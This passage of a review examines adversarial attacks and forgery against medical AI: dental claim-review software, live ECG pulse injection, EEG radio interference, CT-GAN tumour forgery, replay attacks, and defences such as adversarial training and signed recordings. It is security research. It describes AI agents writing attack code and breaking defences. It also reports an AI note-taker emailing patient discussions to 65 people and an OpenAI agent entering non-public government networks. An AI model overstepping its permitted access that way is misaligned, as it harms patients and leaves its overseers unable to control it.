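Some dental insurers now use AI to review claims. *More plans using or considering using A.I. in claims processing* (2023), from the US dental plans' association NADP, reports that four of 14 responding companies used AI to review X-rays. *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing*, an Anthem notice to brokers covering 12 states, says the insurer was starting to match X-rays, gum measurements and dentists' notes against each plan's rules, with human oversight. MIT News names Guardian and Delta Dental as users of Overjet, whose software marks cavities and measures bone loss on X-rays. In Dentistry33's *Overjet Launches the Next Evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform*, Overjet says its customers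 include most of the ten largest US dental insurers and describes automatic approval for hundreds of procedure codes.

How these systems divide work between software and people matters to an attacker. Dental Products Report's *Pearl Granted Patent for AI-Powered Claims Processing Tech* describes a design from the dental AI company Pearl in which software reads the X-ray and compares its findings with the treatment on the claim. If they fit, the software accepts the claim automatically; otherwise it sends the claim to a human examiner. An alteration that fools the software therefore doesn't have to fool a person, unless the insurer also audits some approved claims. In a hospital, by contrast, a doctor often looks at the same tracing or scan as the model.

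The evidence for other kinds of insurance is thinner. In DataSpring's survey, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025), 78% of medical plans reported using AI to process requests for prior authorisation, which is an insurer's approval before treatment, but a differently worded question gave 44%. The percentages for individual tasks fit a sample of only nine medical plans and three dental ones. The only use of images that any plan named was "X-ray analysis", apparently by a dental plan, and none mentioned ECGs.

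In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency accepted AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, for use in drug trials. The pathologist still reviews the result, so a sponsor who altered the images would have to deceive the pathologist as well as the tool.

Finlayson's missing condition therefore holds for dental X-rays and partly for some trial images. A false result from an ECG model such as EchoNext, which suggests who should have a heart ultrasound, could lead to an unnecessary scan or a missed one. That affects treatment, but few people would be paid directly for changing the result.

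### Attack or workaround?

Some people who manipulate a model's input may be correcting its answer. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, criticised the *Science* article on these grounds. An adversarial example changes the input so that a right answer becomes wrong, and a workaround does the reverse. Researchers in a laboratory can tell the two apart because they know the right answer, but in a clinic often nobody does, so the same edit could be either.

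Slee describes welfare offices in Ontario where software took over decisions about what clients should receive. Caseworkers learned to enter data to get the decisions they believed the client's needs and the law required. He expects doctors to do the same with medical AI. He also objects that the *Science* article mostly treats the provider as the attacker, although critics have accused some insurers of routinely denying claims and then paying the patients who appeal, knowing that many won't.

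Dentists are already getting advice on how to work around insurers' claim-review software. In Dentistry33's *Q&A*, a promotional interview for a dental AI product, a dentist recommends submitting pictures of fractured teeth with a claim because they often make the software send it to a human reviewer. If the pictures show the patient's own teeth, this is a request for a second opinion and hardly an attack. Pearl sells insurers software for judging claims. It also sells dental practices a tool that checks the quality of their X-rays, and advertises that the tool improves approvals by making sure images meet insurers' requirements.

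Slee is right that counting manipulated inputs would exaggerate the harm. The *Science* article itself describes a doctor who types special phrases into a record so that an insurer's algorithm will allow opioids for a patient who desperately needs them, which is a workaround by Slee's definition. His argument also suggests a non-technical remedy, since a quick, fair appeal gives an honest doctor less reason to manipulate anything.

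His objection is much weaker for a calculated perturbation. Describing high blood pressure instead of metabolic syndrome still tells the insurer something true about the patient, but noise added to an X-ray contains no information about the tooth and works as well for a healthy tooth as for a decayed one. Once people start adding such noise, whatever their reasons, the model's answer no longer depends on the patient. Insurers don't need adversarial examples to game the system, because they control the software and can make it stricter.

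### When swapping the record is easier

A dishonest dentist can deceive an insurer by reusing X-rays, without calculating anything. InsuranceNewsNet's *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough*, a press release from Pearl, describes a provider who used one X-ray of a toothless mouth to get expensive dentures approved for almost 40 patients. Another submitted the same patient's X-rays 18 times, and several used the same X-rays for patients of very different ages. In the version on its own website, Pearl estimates that such schemes add $3 billion to $6 billion to the $12.5 billion of dental fraud already assumed. Pearl was selling the remedy, so its total may be too high, but the individual cases are plausible.

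The remedy fingerprints each image and compares it with images from earlier claims. Dentistry has therefore already reached the second stage of the melanoma story, in which insurers check where an image comes from.

Such a check changes which kind of fraud pays. The expected profit from a false claim is roughly

$$V = pG - qL - c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the insurer pays, $G$ the payment, $q$ the chance of getting caught, $L$ the penalty and $c$ the cost of preparing the image. Suppose the payment is $1,000 and the penalty, including the damage to the dentist's career, is $50,000. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

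| Method | Chance of payment | Chance of getting caught | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's X-ray, no check | 90% | 1% | $0 | $400 |
| Subtly altered X-ray, no check | 60% | 0.5% | $20 | $330 |
| Another patient's X-ray, duplicate check | 50% | 40% | $0 | −$19,500 |
| Subtly altered X-ray, duplicate check | 60% | 0.5% | $20 | $330 |

Without a duplicate check, the dentist does better by reusing an old X-ray than by subtly altering a new one. The check makes reuse ruinous but doesn't catch the subtle alteration, because that image is new and belongs to the right patient. A plausibility check, such as whether the teeth fit the patient's age and earlier X-rays, would have the same effect. It would also hinder someone who used an image generator to make a completely new X-ray.

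However, the subtle alteration fools only the software. A human examiner who looks at the altered X-ray sees a healthy tooth and rejects the claim, whereas another patient's X-ray, which shows real decay, would fool the examiner too. But the altered X-ray gives the dentist an excuse. It is still recognizably an X-ray of the right patient, so the dentist can blame the insurer's software for misreading it.

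Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of the data at the moment of capture, so that investigators can tell whether anyone changed it later. This is a different check from Pearl's, and it would expose a calculated perturbation too. It wouldn't expose choices made before capture, such as the camera angle, or picking the most favourable of several pictures. Finlayson expects doctors to find these choices more appealing than sending a fake, for legal and moral reasons. Researchers have found that rotating an image by the right amount can fool a model.

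An attacker who can rewrite a stored ECG in a hospital can often replace it with another patient's or edit the written report, and would usually do one of these because they are easier than crafting an adversarial change. If a doctor also reads the tracing, a replacement misleads both the doctor and the model, while an imperceptible change leaves the doctor with an accurate tracing and a strange result from the model.

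A hybrid model under arrangement B, in which the recording device sends the features separately, may add an even easier way to commit fraud. For example, guidelines for a type of pacemaker that makes both sides of the heart beat together favour patients whose QRS complex lasts at least 150 milliseconds. If an insurer's software relied on the QRS duration in a submitted field, a dishonest clinic could type 152 instead of 145 without altering the tracing. The clinic would need to alter the tracing only if the software also measured the QRS duration from it and compared the result with the submitted number. Like the duplicate check on X-rays, this consistency check would prevent the simple fraud but leave a more technical one possible.

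### How much skill does it take?

Network security is a useful comparison because companies there face real attackers every day. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) quotes researchers who worked with industry: "Real attackers don't compute gradients." Those researchers couldn't identify anyone who had done so.

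Some of the reasons network detectors are hard to attack also apply to medicine. An attack on a detector's features has to become real network traffic, just as an attack on ECG features has to become a believable tracing. An outsider also can't see the detector's output, so they can't learn from repeated attempts.

Other reasons to doubt that attacks are practical apply less well to medical models. A dentist learns whether the insurer paid each claim, and Chang and colleagues note that clinicians can usually submit data to a hospital's model and see its output. elShehaby and Matrawy found that frequent retraining on new data makes attacks less effective, even without training on attacked examples. But a medical model that a regulator has cleared usually stays the same between versions, which gives an attacker more time.

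AI agents have also lowered the barrier posed by the mathematics. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language models a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests. The agents had to write all the code. One test was a one-step gradient attack. Another moved a patient's data in small steps towards those of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and counted the steps needed to reverse the model's answer. Each agent attempted six tasks three times.

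Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, for totals of about $12 and $8, or less than a dollar a run. The older GPT-4o completed 11 and cost $27. Claude took roughly 25 minutes for all six tasks. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so this ability is neither new nor limited to the best current models.

The tasks were easier than a real attack on an ECG product. Eniolade supplied the steps of each method, and the clinical models were small and read tables of numbers. Half the tasks used 30 measurements computed from images of breast cells. On the simplest of these models, the gradient attack reduced the AUROC from above 0.99 to almost zero. But the agents changed the measurements directly and did not have to produce an image of cells with those measurements.

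Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding test in *AutoAdvExBench*. They gave agents the paper and code for each of 75 defences against adversarial images and asked for images that defeated it. Twenty-four were tidy teaching versions, and 51 were real defences in researchers' own, often messy, code. In the first version of the study, the best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them. In the final version, the strongest group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching versions.

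Attacks on some of those defences had already been published, which might have helped the agents, although Carlini and colleagues found that even showing an agent the relevant attack paper made little difference. The agents are also old, so current ones could probably do much better than 37%. In *Claudini*, a 2026 study, agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed existing methods.

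Agents can probably also write the smooth approximations that an attack on a hybrid model's features may need. But they can't provide access to the patient's signal or a copy of a private model. For someone who already has both, the technical cost of an attack is now small compared with the value of a single false claim.

### Five possible attackers

The table applies the six conditions to five kinds of attacker. The judgements are rough and cover only subtle alterations, not fraud or sabotage in general.

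| Condition | Patient | Clinician or provider | Trial sponsor | Outside intruder | Device supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Sometimes | Strong where payment depends on the output | Strong | Ransom or sabotage | Weak |
| Access to the input | Signal, during recording | Signal, features or both | Signal, features or both, if it holds the data | Depends on the point of entry | Signal, features or both |
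| Knowledge of the model | Little | Moderate, from queries | Often good | Little, unless a public copy exists | Complete, if it also makes the model |
| No easier way | No | Only where an automated gate checks images | Perhaps, if auditors check the data | Rarely | No |
| Survives processing and review | Unlikely | Likely at an automated gate | Likely, if no person rereads the data | Uncertain | Likely |
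| Output changes treatment or payment | Sometimes | Yes, for some dental claims | Yes, if the regulator accepts it | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Some patients may have reasons to want a wrong diagnosis. Chang and colleagues suggest that some might hide a stigmatized condition, while others might exaggerate a condition to move up a waiting list for surgery. A patient can alter the signal before the software computes any features, for instance by moving during a recording or letting someone else wear the monitor. The features will then match the altered signal. Patients can't normally edit the features alone, or rewrite a stored signal and its features together. Nearly all of them would also be unable to control thousands of voltages precisely, and exaggerating symptoms to a doctor is much simpler.

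Clinicians and their practices come closest to meeting all six conditions. They make the recording, so they can influence the signal before the software measures it. A practice that sends its own files to an insurer can also edit the features alone, or alter a stored signal and recompute the features to match. A nurse or doctor in a large hospital may be able to correct a measurement but not edit the stored waveform. The motive to attack depends on the payer. A dentist whose claims must pass an automated check has one, but a cardiologist whose model only suggests an ultrasound may not.

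A trial sponsor may have the best opportunity if it holds the raw recordings. It can alter a wearable's signal and rerun the feature software, so the derived features still match the signal. It may also know months in advance which algorithm will measure the result, and it can test alterations privately as often as it likes. Auditors look for easier ways to cheat, such as leaving out inconvenient patients or inventing measurements, but a tiny change to thousands of genuine recordings would be harder to find. The main risk for the sponsor is that any of the people involved could report it. The sponsor also loses its access if an independent laboratory receives the recordings directly from the clinics.

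An outside intruder's options depend on where they break in. Between the recorder and the feature software, they can alter the signal, and the software will compute the features from the altered version. In the records system, the features may be stored in separate fields, so the intruder could change them alone or along with the signal. Chang and colleagues point to known weaknesses in hospital image archives and to the old versions of Windows that many hospitals still run, and researchers have intercepted scans inside a working hospital with its permission. Access is therefore possible, but the intruder also needs something to gain from one patient's wrong diagnosis. A criminal with that access can lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom, so they probably have little reason to falsify a diagnosis. The main exception is someone who wants to harm or discredit a particular patient without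 leaving an obvious trace.

A device supplier can change the signal, the features or both before anyone else sees them. A company that makes the recorder but not the model has little to gain, except perhaps by making a competitor's model look unreliable. Chang and colleagues imagine a supplier of AI services who knows everything about a model and helps clinicians bill for treating healthy patients. They attacked BiomedCLIP, a public model trained on medical images and text, using 100 images that it had classified correctly. After a white-box attack, it classified only 5% of them correctly. But the model mostly had to identify the kind of image, such as brain MRI or bone X-ray, rather than distinguish healthy patients from ill ones, so the test provides little evidence about false diagnoses. A supplier who runs the model wouldn't need the attack, because it could make the software return whatever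 answer the clinicians wanted.

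## Has such an attack worked on real equipment or in a real hospital?

Such attacks have worked only in part. Researchers have added false heartbeats to a live ECG, but the attack mostly failed. Researchers have also taken control of brain-computer interfaces by radio, though not to change a diagnosis, and intercepted a scan of a dummy in a working hospital. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a calculated perturbation to fool a diagnostic model in patient care, although such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

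### Attacks on sensors

Some attacks that sound physical happened mostly in software. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, describe an attack on an app that predicts blood sugar and recommends insulin doses. The commercial app's model is confidential, so they attacked a public model, using stored data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They assumed an attacker could change readings sent from the sensor to the phone, because other researchers had found weaknesses in Bluetooth, but they didn't intercept a real sensor's signal.

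The simulated attacker tried to make the model predict high blood sugar when the patient's level was normal or low, which could lead to a fatal insulin overdose. When patients were fasting and had normal levels, the attack succeeded 67% of the time for the patient most resistant to the attack and 100% of the time for the least resistant.

This attack was closer to forgery than to an adversarial example. The attacker replaced the fasting patients' readings with values between 125 and 499 milligrams per decilitre, which count as high. A model that predicted high blood sugar was therefore making a reasonable prediction from false data. A later glucose study, *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), still simulates the attack.

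In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) put an EEG cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity much as a scalp does, and transmitted radio signals from about a metre away. The equipment recorded the signals as if they were brain waves. The researchers then scaled the recorded interference to the size of ordinary brain recordings and added it, in software, to a public dataset used for detecting epileptic seizures.

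Their experiment is useful because it compares raw signals and derived features under the same interference. Five classifiers read features that describe the signal's strength at different frequencies, and a neural network read the raw signal, but no model read both. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Model | Input | No attack | 10-hertz wave | Noise at 4 to 7 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
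| Logistic regression | Features | 99% | 47% | 67% |
| Support vector machine | Features | 99% | 29% | 27% |
| Decision tree | Features | 98% | 88% | 62% |
| Random forest | Features | 99% | 83% | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 97% | 79% | 27% |
| Neural network | Raw signal | 99% | 37% | 20% |

Most of the feature-based classifiers did better than the neural network against the simple wave, but the random forest did just as badly as the network against the noise. Both models apparently labeled every recording a seizure, which would score 20% because a fifth of the recordings showed seizures. The noise fell within a range of frequencies that the features measure, so it changed the features as well as the signal.

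The attacker didn't need to know anything about the models. But the interference was about as large as the brain signals, and the researchers didn't ask neurologists whether the recordings still looked normal. An ECG would be harder to disturb this way because a QRS spike is often about a thousandth of a volt, while EEG signals measure millionths of a volt.

In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) sent false brain waves by radio to three working EEG devices: a research device, an open-source device and a consumer headset. They made a virtual keyboard type any letter they chose, crashed a drone and made a meditation app report a false mental state. According to a review, *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), the electrode wires acted as antennas, and the attack worked through walls and at a range of about three metres. A strong enough signal could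 completely override the user's own brain activity. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues warn that the same method could cause serious misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests, but they didn't test a diagnostic model.

Foo Kune, Fu and colleagues (2013) had already warned that attackers could use electromagnetic interference to change the readings of analog sensors, including those used for ECGs. *HHK* (2026), a paper on securing wearable sensors, cites a 2025 physical attack that uses liquid crystal to imitate a heartbeat in front of an optical pulse sensor.

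These physical attacks alter the signal before any software computes features from it, so a hybrid model's features would match the altered signal under arrangement A or B.

### False beats in a live ECG

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, tested an attack on a person's ECG during the recording. They targeted a neural network that labels one heartbeat at a time. They tried to make it label normal beats as S beats, which start too early in or near the upper chambers, or as V beats, which start too early in the lower chambers. Occasional early beats are usually harmless, but frequent or consecutive ones can lead a doctor to prescribe medication.

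An attacker can't calculate a separate change for a heartbeat that hasn't happened yet. Ono and colleagues therefore computed one short pulse $b$ for each false label, designed to work on any beat:

$$\max_b\; \mathbb{E}_{h,s}\big[\log P(y_t \mid h + T_s(b))\big] - \lambda \sum_f \big|M(f)\,\hat{b}(f)\big|$$

The first part raises the probability of the false label $y_t$, averaged over many heartbeats $h$. $T_s$ moves the pulse to a random position $s$ within the beat, since the attacker can't control the timing exactly. The second part, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes pulse strength at frequencies that ECG software filters out as noise, since these won't reach the model. $\hat{b}(f)$ is the strength of the pulse at frequency $f$, and $M(f)$ is 1 for frequencies that the filters remove and 0 for the rest.

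In simulation, the pulses produced the chosen label 65% of the time for S and 56% for V. The S pulse reached 19% of the heartbeat's full height, and the V pulse reached 40%. For a beat one millivolt tall, that is about 0.2 and 0.4 millivolts, or 20 and 40 times the 0.01-millivolt limit in the earlier examples.

For the live test, the researchers attached an electrode to the chest of a volunteer with a healthy heart. Their equipment monitored the signal for five seconds, measured the height and spacing of the beats, and then added pulses to the signal by wire in the same rhythm. They recorded ten two-minute runs with each pulse, at 40 injections per run, and ten runs without injections.

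At the simulated success rates, each run should have contained about 26 false S beats or 22 false V beats. The attack added only about 5 S beats or 3 V beats per run, even though the researchers had full knowledge of the model.

Several things got in the way:

- **Timing.** The equipment predicted the next beats from their average spacing, but the time between heartbeats varies. A pulse that landed on the QRS spike could also change the beat's maximum height. Because the software rescales every beat to a standard height, that would change the shape of the whole beat.
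- **Filters and hardware noise.** The pulse could use only the frequencies that pass the filters, and the equipment didn't reproduce it perfectly.
- **Beat detection.** Before the network sees anything, software finds the heartbeats and cuts the recording into pieces. A large pulse can make it detect a heartbeat that doesn't exist, so the researchers had to limit the pulse's height.

The researchers assumed that nobody would look at the recording. A specialist who did would probably have been suspicious too, because the pulses were clearly visible as noise.

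Software computes a heartbeat's position from the voltages, so the position is a derived feature. The neural network read only the waveform of each beat, but the beat detector still restricted the attack. This is some physical evidence for Han and colleagues' argument that coarse features are harder to manipulate. The pulses changed the shape of the beats without making them come early, so a hybrid model that read the R-R intervals might have rejected many of the false S and V labels. Ono and colleagues didn't test such a model.

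### What the ECG result means

Even without injections, the network labelled about 12 of the volunteer's normal beats per run as S, an error rate of 7.8%. The 5 additional S beats are a modest increase, and because the paper reports only averages, it is hard to tell how much of it was chance.

However, the figure of 3 to 5 beats includes only those given the label that the attacker wanted. In the runs with the V pulse, the network seems to have labelled about 45 beats as S, some 33 more than in the runs without injections. An attacker who only wanted the recording to look abnormal would have done much better than the 3 to 5 beats suggest. But the researchers didn't test a meaningless pulse of the same size, which might have caused as many errors.

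Ono and colleagues argue that a dishonest doctor would need only a few successes, because three or four S beats in a row can signal a problem. A rough calculation, using the volunteer's heart rate of about 75 beats a minute, supports this. If the network's errors were independent, it would label three normal beats in a row as S about once every half hour without an attack, and roughly every two minutes during continuous injection, when about one beat in five received the S label. However, a monitor that raises a false alarm every half hour in a healthy person probably wouldn't stay in use for long.

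The researchers conclude that the attack would need a hospital staff member with access to the device and inside knowledge of the model. Without that knowledge, the attack would probably succeed even less often. But staff are also the people most likely to notice the strange noise in the recording.

These results come from an early prototype, so better timing and a better pulse could raise the success rate. Ono and colleagues also think that someone with moderate skill could make the equipment small enough to hide in a monitor.

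### Forged tumours and a real hospital network

The best evidence on access to a hospital comes from a study of CT scans. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the security of a hospital's radiology department with its permission. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to install a small hidden computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that stores the images.

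They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The workstation sent them twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but wasn't. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The company that supplied the image-storage software, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because it was "not common practice".

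Some hospitals have probably fixed this since 2019, but old equipment slows the process. *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with a security researcher about hospital devices that stay in use for 15 or 20 years. The researcher says that updating such a device can disrupt care or invalidate its safety certification, so hospitals may have to isolate it from the rest of the network instead.

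Someone with this access could add a subtle perturbation to a scan, but Mirsky and colleagues forged its contents instead. They trained one GAN to add lung cancers and another to remove them. The software cuts out a small block of the scan, blanks its centre and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise and pastes the block back.

Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered any of them. Cancers had been added to 30 scans and removed from another 30, and the remaining 20 were unaltered. A lung-cancer model that won a $1 million competition in 2017 read the same scans.

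| Reader | Added cancers accepted as real | Patients whose removed cancer went undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| AI model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists agreed that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed something odd, some noise where a cancer had been.

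The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the forgeries in 20 new scans. The paper gives two sets of results. In one, added cancers still fooled them 60% of the time and removed cancers 87%. In the other, the figures are 70% and 90%. There were only five scans of each kind, so neither set is precise, but the warning clearly helped more with added cancers than with removed ones. The radiologists also wrongly suspected some genuine scans.

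Crude forgeries were much easier to detect. When the researchers automatically pasted real tumours into ten other patients' scans, the radiologist with five years' experience caught all ten, but also suspected three of ten genuine scans.

The radiologists and the AI made nearly the same mistakes because the forgery changed whether the scans showed cancer. The attack was therefore a forgery, like the altered mammograms in Zhou and colleagues' study, rather than an adversarial example. Radiomics wouldn't have exposed it, because the software would compute its measurements from the forged scan.

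No single experiment tested the whole attack. The hospital test used a dummy, and the radiologists read altered scans from a public collection. But together the experiments show that an intruder could have reached the images in at least one hospital and that doctors couldn't have been relied on to catch the changes.

### The record of real incidents

In 2019, the closest example to a real attack that Finlayson could cite was trial and error with billing codes. There seems to have been no confirmed case of a calculated perturbation since. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had reported a real attack on a blood-glucose system like the one they studied.

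Reports of weaknesses are far more common than reports of attacks, and the two are easy to confuse. Elnawawy and colleagues mention security breaches in pacemakers, but the article they cite is about a recall of 500,000 pacemakers over the risk of hacking. They also examined 20 FDA-authorised AI devices and found known weaknesses in equipment that works with several of them. For example, the camera used with one system for detecting diabetic eye disease came with a Windows 7 computer. An attacker might use that computer to alter the photographs, but the paper doesn't describe anyone doing so.

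Criminals often attack hospitals, usually to steal data or demand a ransom. Mirsky and colleagues mention numerous attacks in 2018 that exposed patients' data and interrupted care. Ransomware often gets in through the outdated systems that Chang and colleagues describe. They also mention malware that prevented hospitals in Illinois from sending insurance claims to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Criminals can therefore reach some of the systems that an attack on a diagnostic model would need, but they use that access for other purposes.

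Two recent incidents with AI in health care also involved AI systems with too much access, rather than someone altering a patient's data to change a diagnosis. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario in 2024, recorded their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people. In the other case, from the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia got into non-public parts of a government network.

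Public incident databases might still contain an attack that researchers and journalists have missed. The FDA collects reports of device malfunctions and injuries, but a hospital that didn't recognise an attack would report it as an ordinary malfunction. The US cybersecurity agency CISA mainly publishes advisories about weaknesses in products, so an attack on one patient may not appear there. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents, so an entry there doesn't necessarily mean a criminal has used the method.

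### Would anyone notice?

Ransomware is almost certainly far more common than subtle tampering with ECGs, but the number of known cases exaggerates the difference. Criminals can't collect a ransom unless the hospital knows about the attack, whereas a subtle change to an ECG works only if nobody notices it.

A wrong diagnosis caused by an attack looks much like any other wrong diagnosis. Ji and colleagues' best model missed 14 of 62 blocked arteries without any attack, so one more miss would hardly stand out. Suppose a hospital's model reads 1,000 ECGs a month and gets 8% of them wrong. By chance, the monthly number of errors will usually vary between about 63 and 97. The hospital often wouldn't find out which readings were wrong, and even if it did, an attacker could add ten errors a month without making the total look unusual.

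Elnawawy and colleagues give further reasons why doctors may miss a false result. Measurements vary a lot among both healthy and sick people, and in an emergency the doctor may have no earlier recordings of the patient to compare. Patients who use a device at home may have nobody to check its results.

Automatic checks can also miss a good forgery. In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, Ugwuabonyi (2026) simulated attacks on 627 recordings that contained both an ECG and an optical pulse signal. In a replay attack, the attacker replaces the current signal with an older stretch of it. When the simulated attacker replayed both signals together, all six detectors did no better than guessing, and a check that the heart rate and pulse timing agreed also failed.

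In the same study, one simulated monitor raised a heart-rate alarm only if the ECG and the pulse signal agreed. Replaying the pulse signal alone suppressed 38% of these alarms in recordings with a real emergency, and replaying both signals suppressed 48%. Without the alarm, the patient would appear stable to hospital staff. Replay is a kind of forgery that requires no knowledge of the model.

Even someone who notices a problem may see only part of it. The researcher in Zorz's interview says a security analyst may see a bedside monitor as a compromised device, while the nurse relies on it for the first warning that something is wrong with the patient. A nurse who doubts a reading would probably repeat the test or call a technician, and neither would normally lead to a search for altered data. An insurer that found altered X-rays would probably treat the case as billing fraud and might never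 publish the method.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the lack of known cases proves. If there have been $n$ attacks, and each has an independent chance $d$ of being discovered, recognised and made public, the chance of hearing about none of them is

$$P(\text{no known cases}) = (1-d)^n$$

If one attack in ten becomes public, there is only a 4% chance that none of 30 attacks would have become public, so there have probably been fewer than 30. If only one in a hundred becomes public, the chance of hearing about none is still 37% after 100 attacks and doesn't fall to 5% until about 300. Nobody knows the true value of $d$. It is probably high for an attack that injures many patients, and very low when a dentist occasionally alters an X-ray to get a claim approved.

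## What reduces the risk, and what do regulators require?

The most dependable defence is to sign each recording digitally when the device makes it, so that any later change can be detected. Changing the model helps less. Training on attacked recordings makes attacks harder but can reduce accuracy, and attackers who knew how the other defences worked have beaten most of them. Regulators have begun to address these attacks, but the FDA's advice on them is still a draft, and the EU rule that explicitly covers them won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

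### Training on attacked recordings

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked recordings labelled with the correct diagnosis. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for those that give the lowest loss under the worst change the attacker can make:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

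The inner maximum is the attack. The software runs PGD against the current network to find a harmful change $\delta$ in which no voltage moves by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is the learning step, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered tracings. Because this step changes the network, the software has to compute new attacks for the next batch. With 20 PGD steps per tracing, training takes about 21 times as much computation as usual.

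For a hybrid model under arrangement A, the altered signal also passes through the feature software, so the loss becomes $L(f_\theta(x+\delta,\, g(x+\delta)),\, y)$. Developers who altered the signal but kept the original features would be training the model against an attack that can't happen, and it might just learn to rely on the features. Under arrangement B, the inner maximum must also include a separate change to the fields $z$, with its own limit.

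Jia and Liao compared three training schemes as defences against their universal pattern, the slow bump that often makes a network diagnose a heart attack. Their ordinary network withstood PGD attacks only 4.1% of the time.

- **Training on PGD tracings:** the network withstood the universal pattern 90.2% of the time.
- **Training on the smooth forgeries alone:** the network withstood ordinary noise attacks just 2.98% of the time, no better than with no defence.
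- **Training on both:** the network reached 90.2% robustness and was 71.2% accurate on unaltered tracings. Jia and Liao recommend this version.

The second scheme may have failed because a universal pattern has much the same shape for every patient. A network can learn to ignore that shape and stay just as sensitive to other shapes.

The 90.2% is probably not an accuracy, since a network that gets 71.2% of unaltered tracings right is unlikely to do better on attacked ones. If it is the percentage of answers that the attack left unchanged, accuracy under attack could be as low as 61%. Jia and Liao don't say whether they computed a new pattern for each defended network. If they reused the old one, they tested only a transfer attack, and that pattern had already failed 69% of the time against an undefended network with a different architecture.

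Training on forgeries may also teach a network to overlook real heart attacks. This could happen if the network learns to call an altered tracing normal when a cardiologist would say it shows a heart attack. Jia and Liao report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether this happened.

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies a lot. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao found that it lowered the F1 score on unaltered 12-lead ECGs only from 0.796 to 0.795. But in Wiedeman and Wang's ensemble, it reduced accuracy on 12-lead ECGs by 22 percentage points.

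Adversarial training has held up better against adaptive attacks than most defences because it doesn't depend on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences, and the only two that didn't rely on hidden gradients were forms of adversarial training. It offers no guarantee, however, and changes to the input larger than those used in training can defeat it.

### Cleaning the input and detecting attacks

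Developers can also try to remove the attacker's changes before the model makes its diagnosis. In the same study, Jia and Liao tested several such methods against the smooth attack:

| Defence | F1, no attack | F1, smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoising method | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
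| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Median smoothing replaces each voltage with the median of its neighbours. This removes isolated spikes, but the smooth attack has none. The denoising method did worse than no defence. Jia and Liao explain that denoisers keep smooth changes, which shows why the method did not help but not why it did harm. Adversarial training did best, but it was trained on the same kind of attack that the test used. Jia and Liao describe no attacks adapted to the individual defences, so all these scores may be too high.

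Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a tracing and takes the most common answer. That slows down every diagnosis, and Jia and Liao consider it unsuitable for real-time monitoring. Its advantage is a mathematical guarantee. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and a proportion $p$ of the noisy copies gives the winning answer. Then no change to the tracing can reverse that answer if its total length is below

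$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared voltages.

This guarantee holds against any adaptive attack, but on a long recording it covers only very small changes to each voltage. With noise of 0.1 millivolts and $p$ at 90%, $R$ is about 0.128 millivolts. Changing all 60,000 voltages of a standard ECG by $\epsilon$ produces a change of length $\epsilon\sqrt{60{,}000}$, or about $245\,\epsilon$. The guarantee therefore ends at about 0.0005 millivolts per voltage, a twentieth of the usual 0.01-millivolt attack limit. More noise would extend it, but 0.1 millivolts is already the height of a small P wave.

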